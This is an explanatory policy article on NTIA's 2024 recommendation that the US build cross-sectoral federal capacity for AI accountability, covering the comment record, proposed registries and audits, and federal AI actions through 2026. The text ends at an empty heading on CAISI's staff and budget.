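# NTIA's 2024 recommendation for cross-sectoral federal capacity on AI accountability

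## Why NTIA called for capacity across sectors, 2023 to March 2024

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the federal government build "horizontal" capacity on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning expertise, powers and shared records that serve every regulator dealing with AI, not just those overseeing one industry. The recommendation was not binding, and as of December 2026 Congress has not enacted it, though several bills introduced in 2026 would create parts of a similar system.

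Congress wrote NTIA into law in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, and has assigned it to manage the radio spectrum that federal agencies use and, more recently, to administer broadband grants. NTIA does not regulate AI, but it advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, and it took up AI in that role. Serena Oduro, an analyst at the nonprofit Data & Society, said in Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* that such advice could influence how agencies carried out the executive order on AI that President Biden had already signed.

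### Many regulators, no AI regulator

The United States has no general AI regulator. Instead, each sectoral regulator applies its own law to AI in the field it oversees. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including those that contain AI, before they go on sale. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to explain why they turned a borrower down, and in 2022 it confirmed that this applies to lenders using complex algorithms. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) describes an April 2023 joint statement in which the bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission committed to enforcing existing law against discriminatory automated systems.

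This arrangement has several advantages. The laws already exist, courts know them, and a company cannot escape them by handing a decision to software. Microsoft's May 2023 white paper *Governing AI* gave the example of a bank, where discrimination in mortgage lending remains unlawful when a model makes the decision.

But the arrangement works only if each agency can tell what the software is doing. Public Knowledge (2023), a consumer advocacy group, praised the agencies for acting early but warned that they may lack resources, especially technologists. Microsoft also expected nearly every agency to need new AI expertise. It gave as examples the Food and Drug Administration, which will have to judge AI in clinical trials, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which will have to judge the use of AI in aircraft design.

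### The 2023 request for comment

On April 13, 2023, NTIA published a request for comment with 34 questions. Most concerned audits, certifications and other ways for a company to show outsiders that its AI system is trustworthy. In Question 30, NTIA asked whether accountability policy should be "sectoral or horizontal, or some combination of the two."

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations or people writing on their behalf. Industry accounted for roughly 48% of the organizational comments, advocacy nonprofits for 37%, and universities and other research bodies for 15%.

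Those totals are a poor measure of support for capacity across sectors. Nearly half of the individual commenters were worried about AI companies training on copyrighted work, which has little to do with how agencies should divide their work. In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which NTIA built from the comments, Goodman (2024) wrote only that the record "surfaces interest" in horizontal capacity. She cited nine organizations and research groups as examples, plus a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In the passages she quoted, two of the nine, USTelecom and Salesforce, asked for consistent expectations across sectors and did not mention a new body. She gave no count of supporters and opponents. Rather than as a vote, the record is best treated as a collection of designs and arguments, some of them good.

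On October 30, 2023, while NTIA was working through the comments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden ordered developers of certain "dual-use foundation models", more capable than any then released, to make disclosures to the federal government. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that companies can build into products in many sectors.) He told the Secretary of Commerce to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, lead work on international standards with the Secretary of State, and report on models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are widely available. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, took on AI testing and evaluation work.

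By March 2024 the government already had some cross-sector capacity, most of it in the Commerce Department, but it had no statutory basis. A president can direct agencies to use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them new ones, which is why NTIA's recommendations repeatedly refer to "existing and/or new authorities."

### From information to consequences

NTIA organized its report around what it called the AI accountability chain. The chain starts with information, which a developer provides by documenting its system, disclosing facts about it and giving outsiders access. Evaluators then use that information to test the system through audits or red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail. The chain ends with consequences, when a court finds the company liable, a regulator acts, or customers go elsewhere.

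NTIA calls the disclosures, documents, access and evaluations "accountability inputs", and they are only a first step toward accountability. If a company has to disclose its training data and its model's known limitations, the disclosure has an effect only if a regulator, litigant or buyer can understand it and has some power to act on it. A government that collects disclosures therefore also needs staff who can read them.

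The report ends with eight recommendations. Under guidance, NTIA asked agencies to write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, improve standard disclosures, and work out how liability rules apply to AI. Under support, it asked them to invest in people and tools for evaluation and to fund research on testing. Under regulatory requirements, it asked them to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed, strengthen the government's capacity to address cross-sectoral risks, and require sound AI governance from federal contractors and grantees. An AI audit, in this usage, is an independent evaluation against transparent criteria. High-risk AI means systems or models that, in their context of use, pose a high risk of harm to people's rights or safety.

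The call for cross-sectoral capacity is seventh on the list. It is an odd fit under "regulatory requirements" because its tasks, which range from keeping registries to coordinating audits, fall on the government rather than on companies. NTIA told policymakers that they could consider each recommendation separately, but the one for mandatory evaluations depends heavily on this one. An agency would need staff who can decide which systems are high-risk and judge whether an evaluation was any good.

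### NTIA's argument

In section 2.4 of the report, NTIA begins its reasoning by siding with the sectoral regulators. AI in health, education, employment, finance and transportation brings particular risks, and finding and reducing them often takes knowledge of the field. Alan Davidson, then NTIA's administrator, told reporters at the launch that high risk would look different from sector to sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). NTIA does not argue for taking AI away from the agencies that already deal with it.

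Goodman then gave two reasons why those agencies are not enough. The first is that not every sectoral regulator has the "sociotechnical" expertise (knowledge of the software and of the people and institutions around it) to define and carry out accountability measures. Hiring more staff at each agency might solve this problem.

The other reason is that some risks belong to no sector, and hiring does not address those. Goodman attributed them to foundation models and to specialized systems used in contexts their makers never intended. Elsewhere in the report, she described an employer that uses an AI system to help choose whom to hire. The employer may need to know whether the data behind the system resemble its own pool of applicants, but the developer has that information. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can question the employer. The same developer may also sell to banks and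 hospitals, whose regulators each see one use of the model, and none of them oversees it as a whole. The Federal Trade Commission comes closest to filling the gap because its consumer-protection powers reach most industries, but those powers target unfair and deceptive conduct and are not a program for testing models.

NTIA concluded that agencies would likely need more capacity and possibly more authority. It also concluded that one or more cross-sectoral bodies might give them technical and legal support and take on other duties.

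This division of labor matches "baseline plus", an idea NTIA took from one commenter, Guardian Assembly. All AI models and applications, in every sector, would meet a common minimum of assurance practices, and riskier ones would have further duties. Sectoral regulators know what can go wrong in a hospital or a bank, so they are well placed to write many of those further duties. Having each agency write its own minimum would work badly, because a developer selling one model into ten industries could face ten sets of paperwork, and the results would be hard to compare.

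Some of the "plus" also falls outside any one sector. Commenters proposed two ways of sorting AI by risk. One is by use, with extra scrutiny for systems that affect safety or rights. The other is by the model's capability, as in Biden's disclosure rule. A capability threshold applies before anyone has chosen a use, so there is no obvious sectoral regulator to enforce it.

The argument seems sound in showing that someone should write a common minimum and someone should monitor general-purpose models, but it does not show that a regulator must do either. NTIA wrote only that combining sectoral and cross-sectoral capacity would "facilitate" baseline plus, which a voluntary standard might also do. Commenters disagreed about whether a regulator was needed.

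### What the commenters wanted at the center

Google's proposal gave the central agency the least power. Under the "hub-and-spoke" model that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, proposed to NTIA, sectoral regulators would oversee AI in their fields with guidance from a central agency like NIST. NIST has no regulatory powers, so all enforcement would stay with the sectoral regulators. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued that AI will touch so many sectors that the country needs regulators who understand the nuances of each, according to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*. Google openly opposed a "Department of AI", as did the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* objected that would-be regulators treat new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and would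 put them through costly certification before sale.

Google has since changed its position somewhat. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* separates frontier AI, the most advanced models, from AI in wide use. For frontier AI, it goes well beyond guidance and proposes a body, called a FARO, that could verify that companies have security practices and incident response plans in place before they release a model.

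Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023), a group of computer scientists and lawyers at Boston University and the University of Chicago, proposed a "meta-agency" in *Before the National Telecommunication and Information*. It would write baseline rules on the safety of AI systems in general and lend its experts to other agencies. Their main reason was that it makes little sense to replicate AI expertise in every specialized agency. They stated explicitly that the meta-agency should support the Federal Aviation Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, not supplant them. Those agencies would in turn advise it on which transparency measures help them most. Goodman's quotation from their summary covers the baseline rules and the lending of experts, but the full comment would also give the meta-agency "its own rulemaking and enforcement actions" across AI systems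 broadly.

Public Knowledge proposed a similar hybrid. Existing regulators would handle the harms already visible in their fields, while a central AI regulator with powers to make and enforce rules would follow the technology as a whole. Congress would have to create this regulator or greatly expand the jurisdiction of an existing agency. The group emphasized the speed of change more than economy. It argued that legislators can't write detailed rules for today's AI that will also suit future systems, so they should give an expert agency a broad mandate and let it adapt. It also thought that a central body would help the United States negotiate common requirements abroad. However, Public Knowledge was wary of defining risk centrally. It warned that a general list of "sensitive domains" could burden regulators needlessly in some areas and miss serious dangers in others that only a specialist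 would spot.

Microsoft proposed dividing regulation by layer of technology. Existing laws and agencies would govern applications, the products people use. A new regulator would license the development and deployment of a small class of highly capable foundation models, along with the data centers that run them. This plan deals directly with the models that have no sectoral regulator, but it offers an agency struggling with an ordinary hiring tool little beyond advice to recruit more AI experts. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) also reported fears of regulatory capture, in which large companies bend the rules to suit themselves, a suspicion the academic proposals had not raised. The worry was fair, because Microsoft was offering to help governments define which models would need a license, and it had built the supercomputer on which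 OpenAI trained GPT-4, then one of the leading models.

Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, asked for dedicated federal oversight of how organizations buy, develop and use AI. In the passage Goodman quoted, it suggested that the government consider a new independent agency or a cabinet-level post. An independent agency could make rules with some autonomy from the White House, while a cabinet officer would answer to the president and could press other departments to act.

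MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, made the most careful case against a central regulator. Its answer to question 30 was also "some combination of the two", but it had a much lighter arrangement in mind. It argued that regulated industries already have ways of managing their own risks, and that AI assurance should be built into those. It also argued that no single team could provide the breadth of oversight the whole country needs, partly because the people affected by AI in different settings see risk differently and tolerate different amounts of it. It added that a single entity whose remit overlaps with or supersedes that of existing regulators "rarely succeeds".

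But MITRE also wanted the agencies to work together. It pointed to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as a common foundation that each regulator could adapt to its own field. Sectors would share lessons through a White House office. MITRE's model for sharing information about failures was a partnership between the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, in which competing airlines pool anonymized safety data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) likewise stressed that many sectors have their own rules, and it too wanted better coordination to avoid a patchwork of guidelines.

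In section 2.4, Goodman quoted MITRE's view that the country should rely on existing regulators and equip them for AI. She did not quote the warning about single entities, which comes two sentences earlier in MITRE's comment. MITRE offered no cases to support "rarely succeeds", and its aviation example comes from one industry with a strong regulator, so it is only indirect evidence that sharing would work between industries. But the warning deserved an answer, because overlap is a real difficulty for any central body that can make binding rules, even one that promises to support other agencies. If the meta-agency required one kind of test for a medical AI system and the Food and Drug Administration required another, somebody would have to decide which prevailed, and neither Canetti and colleagues nor Public Knowledge explained who. A center that only advises avoids this conflict, but it cannot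 make the developer of a general-purpose model do anything.

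## What the recommendation asked for and what it left open

NTIA did not choose between a center that advises and a center that regulates. In section 6.3.2 of the report, Goodman wrote that horizontal capacity would provide common baseline requirements, strengthen the government's expertise, help with risks that cross sectors, improve coordination among sectoral regulators and give the government some regulatory capacity over foundation models. She then listed seven things it could help create:

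1. a national registry of high-risk AI deployments
2. a national database of adverse incidents, with a platform for reporting them
3. a national registry of "disclosable" AI audits
4. federal participation in setting audit standards and certifying auditors
5. review and certification of high-risk deployments, systems or models before release
6. periodic collection of claim substantiation (evidence that a system does what the company says it does) for systems already in use
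7. coordination with agencies in "non-adversarial states"

Goodman gave each task one line and did not say who would file what, or whether filing would be mandatory. Some of the answers are in earlier chapters, where she described the regulatory systems NTIA was drawing on. The others depend on what each task would need to work.

### Registries and incident reports

The federal government had already begun a registry of its own AI deployments. Agencies were publishing their AI uses on AI.gov, and the Office of Management and Budget had drafted guidance that would require them to identify publicly which of their systems affect safety or rights. Connecticut, Texas and California had passed laws requiring inventories of AI in state government.

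A national registry would presumably extend this to private deployers, such as hospitals, banks and employers that use AI systems. They would describe each system and what they had done to protect people's rights and safety. One commenter wanted the registry to give nontechnical readers an overview, and it would also show regulators which deployers use which systems. The White House can order agencies to file such entries, but private companies would probably need a legal duty, since they have the least reason to disclose their riskiest deployments. Goodman cautioned that a registry could also show attackers where systems are weak.

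The second task concerns adverse incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or could have. Goodman wanted the database to include near misses because "'safe' means more than the absence of accidents." Deployers and members of the public would report incidents. Regulators would use the reports to spot patterns, and developers would use them to find faults that appear only after release. The maker of an image generator, for instance, can't do much about deepfakes without learning how people have adapted and misused its product.

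She offered as models the Food and Drug Administration's incident database, which she called "exemplary", and the Federal Aviation Administration's Aviation Safety Reporting System. She treated them as similar, but the law requires device makers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products, while pilots and air traffic controllers report to the aviation system voluntarily.

That difference matters because Goodman warned that the database could receive too few reports or too many. Getting enough reports might require incentives or mandates for deployers, and ordinary people would need practical ways to report. But if the government defined incidents loosely or managed the platform badly, it could get too many reports. A legal duty to report would bring in more data but worsen over-reporting, especially if companies filed everything to be safe. The Organisation for Economic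 Co-operation and Development avoided relying on company reports by building its AI incident monitor from international news stories, but that method finds only what journalists notice. As a milder form of pressure, Goodman suggested that auditors check whether a company contributes adequately to an incident database.

### Audits and the people who do them

The audit registry would hold reports by independent evaluators. Auditors or their clients would file them, and buyers and regulators could consult them before relying on a system. "Disclosable" implies that some audits would stay private, but Goodman did not say which ones or who would decide. The registry could run on voluntary filings, but companies would then have a strong incentive to file only the flattering audits. The reports would also have to be comparable. She found the documents that developers publish about their models so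 inconsistent that a reader could not easily tell whether a developer was evading a question or did not know the answer.

NTIA drew on financial auditing for its approach to audit standards and auditor certification. In his launch speech, *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, Davidson (2024) argued that people can tell whether a company has the money it claims because accountants share accepted practices and auditors are accredited and held responsible.

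In US finance, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognizes them. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers the accounting firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and penalizes those that break the rules. The SEC approves the board's rules, standards and budget.

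NTIA's fourth task is much smaller and requires no duty on companies. Federal staff would help write standards and certify auditors, and would represent federal agencies' needs so that private and government audits are compatible. Their participation would be useful because industry dominates the bodies that write technical standards, and the main international bodies usually take about three years to produce one. NTIA also found that access to the standards commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700.

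Taking part in standards work does not let the government inspect auditors or bar them from practice. Several commenters feared that auditors would be lenient with the companies that pay them. In section 2.9, Goodman agreed that the government should act as a "backstop" to make sure independent auditors do adequate work, but she did not include inspecting them among the seven tasks.

### Certification before release and evidence afterwards

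Pre-release certification is the only one of the seven tasks that could by itself keep a product off the market. Its model is how the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which the agency sorts into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices are exempt from premarket review. Makers of most Class II devices must notify the agency before selling them, and most Class III devices need its approval.

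Goodman thought notification could be instructive for limited-risk AI but warned that it might slow or discourage development. She considered mandatory certification of every AI system impractical and took seriously the concern that licensing would favor large incumbents over newcomers. For the systems that certification did cover, a developer or deployer would submit documentation and test results, and government reviewers, or evaluators they recognized, would decide whether the system met the criteria. Certifying general-purpose models would require a new statute, since no agency had the kind of power over them that the Food and Drug Administration has over medical devices.

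Claim substantiation applies later, as developers update their systems and customers find new uses for them. Companies would regularly submit evidence that a system still performs as advertised, and central staff or the relevant sectoral regulator would check it. The Federal Trade Commission already pursues false claims. In 2015, for example, it acted against marketers of apps that supposedly detected melanoma from phone pictures of moles. But the agency has to find the claim and build a case first. Regular filings would put the initial burden on the company. Careful companies might file voluntarily, but others would need a legal requirement. Davidson also wanted companies to face liability for breaking their own terms of service, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA’s Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of ‘High-Risk’ AI Systems* (2024).

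Under the seventh task, governments would exchange what the other six produce. Companies would have no new obligations, although agencies might need legal permission to share confidential filings. Goodman wanted inspectors in different countries to judge AI products by comparable criteria. The European Union already required annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, so US agencies would have had at least one experienced counterpart.

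### An illustration: one model, three users

Suppose a hospital, a bank and an employer all buy software built on the same foundation model. The hospital uses it to summarize patient records, the bank to assess loan applications and the employer to rank job applicants. The developer then updates the model, and the new version misreads dates that put the day before the month, so it takes 3/11 to mean March 11 instead of 3 November. One patient's summary now gives the wrong date for their last dose. At the bank and the employer, people with documents from abroad seem to have gaps in their work history.

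If only sectoral regulators are involved, these look like three unrelated problems. The hospital may report its error to the Food and Drug Administration if the software counts as a medical device. The bank must give rejected borrowers a reason, but "short employment history" would not seem unusual. A job applicant who suspects discrimination complains to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which questions the employer, but the employer doesn't know that the model changed. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue the developer for advertising accuracy the model lacks, but only after someone noticed the fault.

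With the seven tasks in place, the hospital and the job applicant both report to the incident platform. Staff there see that the reports involve the same model, find the bank in the deployment registry and alert the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the audit registry they find an earlier test of how well the model reads documents, and because the auditor followed a common standard, they can have someone repeat it on the new version. When the developer next substantiates its claims, it has to show that its accuracy figures still hold. Agencies in Europe, where day-first dates are normal, may have seen the fault already and passed on a warning. Pre-release review would catch the fault only if the rules treated an update as a new release and the reviewers thought to test foreign dates.

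Even then, the deployment registry would have to record which model each product runs on, a detail Goodman did not specify. Someone would also need the power to order the developer to fix the model, and the three regulators and the central staff might all lack that power.

### Location, powers and money

Goodman wrote that the capacity would be useful "wherever housed", and the executive summary allows for either existing agencies or new bodies. It says only that the capacity "could" include the tasks it lists. In section 5.1, she listed a federal regulator with cross-sectoral authority over AI standards among the ideas that commenters had drawn from finance, but she did not include it in the recommendation. In section 5.4, she wrote that any body regulating AI across sectors should be able to help organizations as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency does with cybersecurity,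 but this does not commit NTIA to creating such a body.

Congress was already considering very different designs, and supporters of each could have cited NTIA's recommendation. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a new agency that could audit AI developers and license those building high-risk systems. A bill from a group led by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would have set up a body of industry experts to advise the Commerce Department on standards, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*.

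The list of tasks also became shorter and vaguer in NTIA's own summaries. The executive summary lists three: maintaining the registries, coordinating on audit standards and auditor certification, and providing "evaluation, certification, documentation, coordination, and disclosure oversight, as needed". The last presumably covers pre-release certification and claim substantiation, but it names neither. Work with other countries is missing unless "coordination" includes it. In a fact sheet published with the report, NTIA (2024) also left out the coordination on audit standards, and Axios mentioned only the registries.

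NTIA also did not settle what the common baseline would contain. Writing the baseline was the first purpose Goodman gave for horizontal capacity, but it is not one of the seven tasks. In *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, the law firm Wiley Rein presented those tasks as the recommended baseline requirements. The mistake was easy to make because section 6.3.2 contains no other list.

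On legal powers, NTIA did not even repeat the phrase "existing and/or new authorities" that it used elsewhere. Goodman quoted Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who said many agencies lacked the power to make companies keep data, code and documentation, the power to subpoena them, the technical ability to audit, and the authority to set rules. Lending experts to those agencies would fix only the shortage of technical ability. According to Roll Call, Davidson told reporters that not all of the recommendations required legislation, which implies that some did.

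Goodman wrote even less about money. In section 6.2, she urged Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, a new body at NIST, and to establish a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to data and computing power. She also asked for investment in federal staff who could conduct and review evaluations. But she did not give a cost for the seven tasks or a budget for whoever would do them. A footnote mentions fees from AI companies that seek government assistance as another possible source of funding, "without taking a position at this time", and cites a study of fees for meat and poultry inspection.

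Fees would suit some tasks better than others. A developer that wants a certificate could pay for its review, as a meatpacker could pay for inspection. But charging people to report incidents would discourage the reports the database depends on, and a public registry has no particular customer to charge. Those two tasks would probably need regular appropriations.

### Objections on publication

News coverage in March 2024 focused more on mandatory audits than on horizontal capacity, but the objections to audits matter here because several of the seven tasks depend on audits. Hodan Omaar, a policy manager at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, called the report "a mixed bag" in *NTIA's AI Stance Shows a Worrying Tilt Toward Favoring Regulation*. She welcomed its proposals for guidance and support but objected to the regulatory ones, which she thought would divert money from hiring AI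 developers and engineers to hiring "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt better to a fast-changing technology.

The concern about money is reasonable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which would hurt a startup far more than it would Google. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing AI. Omaar gave no figures of her own.

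Goodman thought the costs were manageable and passed on several suggestions for reducing them. Auditors could build on companies' internal checks, or ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. A shared standards board could keep people from paying repeatedly to develop the same audit standards, which supports the case for horizontal capacity. Some of the tasks also need few auditors. An incident database, for example, mostly needs people to collect and analyze reports. Omaar herself agreed that regulators need better tools and data.

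Omaar was right that a voluntary framework is easier to revise than a statute. Goodman relied heavily on NIST's voluntary framework herself, but pointed out that flexible standards often provide ways to measure a risk without setting a limit on it. A company can follow such a standard and still sell a system that most people would consider unsafe. She therefore recommended that federal policy "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices". Her evidence on this point was thin, mostly legal scholarship about cybersecurity, and Omaar offered no evidence that voluntary frameworks work better.

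The practical objection, that auditors are not ready, is harder to answer. Databricks, an AI and data company, told NTIA that the audit industry was not mature enough for mandatory third-party audits, and the research group GovAI said only "a few individuals and organizations" could audit the most advanced models. Goodman conceded that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible and that some requirements might have to start later. According to Roll Call, Davidson said building a good auditing system could take years.

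But she also argued that "forcing functions" would speed things up. If companies know they will need audits by a certain date, people have a reason to train as auditors and standards bodies have a reason to finish their work. Financial auditing developed partly through legal requirements that followed the crash of 1929 and the Enron scandal. Her chapter on environmental and social reporting gives more mixed support. Audits in that field became more standardized as investors and governments demanded better reports, but she cited a warning that vague criteria can turn certification into "cheap talk". Requiring AI audits before the standards are ready could produce a lot of bad ones, so the government would have to start work on standards and auditor certification well in advance.

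Other critics argued in 2023, before NTIA published its conclusions, that an approach built on audits would be too weak. The advocacy groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that frameworks relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned that companies might commission audits to escape liability. Canetti and colleagues, who had proposed the meta-agency, wanted firm limits on how companies could build and deploy AI, as well as procedures for examining it.

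Goodman accepted part of this criticism. She wrote that audits do not replace regulatory inspections and that accountability inputs do not replace liability rules. But most of the seven tasks involve gathering or sharing information, and NTIA left Congress and the agencies to decide what to do when that information shows a system is dangerous.

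## What the executive branch did, March 2024 to December 2026

Most of what the Biden administration did on AI after March 2024 was already under way when NTIA published its report. One day later, on March 28, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB had circulated a draft the previous November, and Goodman discussed it in the report, so the rules did not come from NTIA's recommendation.

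Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and say which of them affected people's rights or safety. The agency had to assess the likely impact of each of those systems, test it in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it. An agency that could not do this by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it got an extension or its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

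By the end of 2024, federal agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their inventories. The inventories look a little like the national registry of high-risk deployments NTIA proposed, but they cover only federal agencies. They leave out a private hospital's system for predicting which patients will get worse, for example, and a bank's credit model. They are therefore of little help to sectoral regulators, which mostly oversee private companies. Intelligence agencies were exempt, and the Defense Department did not have to list individual uses. Trump had ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later.

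### The AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute, at NIST, came closest to reviewing models before release. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. With its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. The testers looked mainly at whether the models could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development.

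The institute had no power to demand a model, delay a release or certify that a model was safe, and both companies had volunteered. The institute's tests also left out most of what sectoral regulators worry about, such as fairness to loan applicants.

In November 2024, the institute set up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks. This was a small version of the expert-lending that Canetti and colleagues wanted from their proposed meta-agency, but it served security agencies rather than agencies like the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The same month, the institute convened a network of similar institutes from eight other countries and the European Union, which was a start on NTIA's seventh task, cooperation with other governments.

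Two other federal efforts were relevant to the list. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office. The Federal Trade Commission brought five cases over deceptive uses of AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. These cases were enforcement after the fact rather than periodic substantiation of claims.

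In July 2024, NTIA published a report on AI models with openly available weights. It advised against restricting them for the time being, and asked the government to collect evidence on their risks and be ready to act on it. Following this advice would again require cross-sectoral federal capacity.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, ending its requirement that developers of the most advanced models make disclosures. Three days later, he directed officials to review everything the government had done under the order and told OMB to rewrite its rules.

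Despite the revocation, OMB's new rules, issued in April 2025, kept several of the old requirements. Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish inventories. OMB merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies still have to test these systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them. OMB put much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but the government's oversight of its own AI continued under a new president, probably because a statute requires the inventories and Trump had started them.

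The AI Safety Institute also survived, with a different name and a narrower purpose. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, but gave it no power to compel anyone. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, assess foreign AI systems, and represent American interests abroad against what the department saw as burdensome regulation.

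The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI a fairly broad supporting role. With the rest of NIST, it was to write guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. It was also to work with companies to include AI in standards for responding to cyber incidents. Much of this is horizontal capacity as NTIA described it, at least on paper. The plan differs from NTIA's recommendation in what sectoral regulators were supposed to do with the help. It called for agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission to set up places where companies could try out AI tools quickly. The Federal Trade Commission was to review its earlier investigations for theories of liability that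 "unduly burden" innovation. In December 2025, the commission set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service and one of the five companies it had pursued in September 2024, and cited the plan as a reason.

### The status of the NTIA report

NTIA had apparently not formally withdrawn its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) by April 2026, when the report's web page was still on the agency's site with no notice of withdrawal. The administration had little reason to withdraw the report, since it bound nobody. Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not cancel it either, because NTIA had begun the work before Biden signed the order. But the report no longer described federal policy. Its web page still referred to federal work "already underway" under the order, which Trump had revoked 14 months earlier.

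### State laws and NTIA's new job

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. He argued that companies, especially startups, could not cope with 50 sets of rules, and that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the laws it considered onerous.

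Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, after the Commerce Department had produced its list of state laws, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Such a standard could serve as the common baseline NTIA wanted. But Trump did not require the FCC to adopt one, and an agency can leave a proceeding open for years. The FCC's authority is also doubtful, because its governing statute deals with communications by wire and radio and gives it no express power over AI models. Even if the FCC did adopt a standard, a weak one that displaced stronger state disclosure rules could leave other regulators with less information than before.

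The order gave NTIA a role through its broadband grants, not through AI oversight. The agency runs a $42.45 billion program of grants to states, and the administration had changed the program's rules so that states would spend less than planned on building networks. Trump told NTIA to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the leftover money, as far as federal law allowed. NTIA, which in 2024 had proposed new federal capacity to hold AI companies accountable, now had to use grants to discourage states from doing so. The legal limit matters because Congress created the grants for broadband without mentioning AI.

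### The June 2026 order on advanced models

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding security flaws that the administration reportedly discussed mandatory reviews of new models, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but put it off, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

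The order Trump signed on June 2 was weaker than the draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with certain models before their public release, while the final order allows up to 30, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Trump also stated that the order did not authorize any mandatory license, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

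The work went to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NIST and two White House offices. They had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring a model's cybersecurity capabilities, which would determine whether it counted as a "covered frontier model". They also had to write a framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and agree with the government on which outside partners should get it first to protect critical infrastructure. A separate clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

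This was more than the AI Safety Institute had been given. It brought several agencies together to work on general-purpose models, where NTIA had identified a gap. But the review covers only cybersecurity, and the clearinghouse is not the incident database NTIA had in mind, because it would cover a flaw in a hospital's software but not a model that gives the hospital the wrong date for a patient's last dose.

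The framework is also secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies had met their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. He called it a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's language. A company that wants federal contracts and goodwill might find a voluntary review hard to refuse, but it is difficult to say how much pressure there is without seeing the framework's text.

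The government has good reasons to classify a test that would show attackers which models are best at hacking. The reasons for keeping the rules for taking part secret are less clear, and regulators, courts and buyers cannot act on a review if they do not know what it covers.

### CAISI's staff, budget and independence

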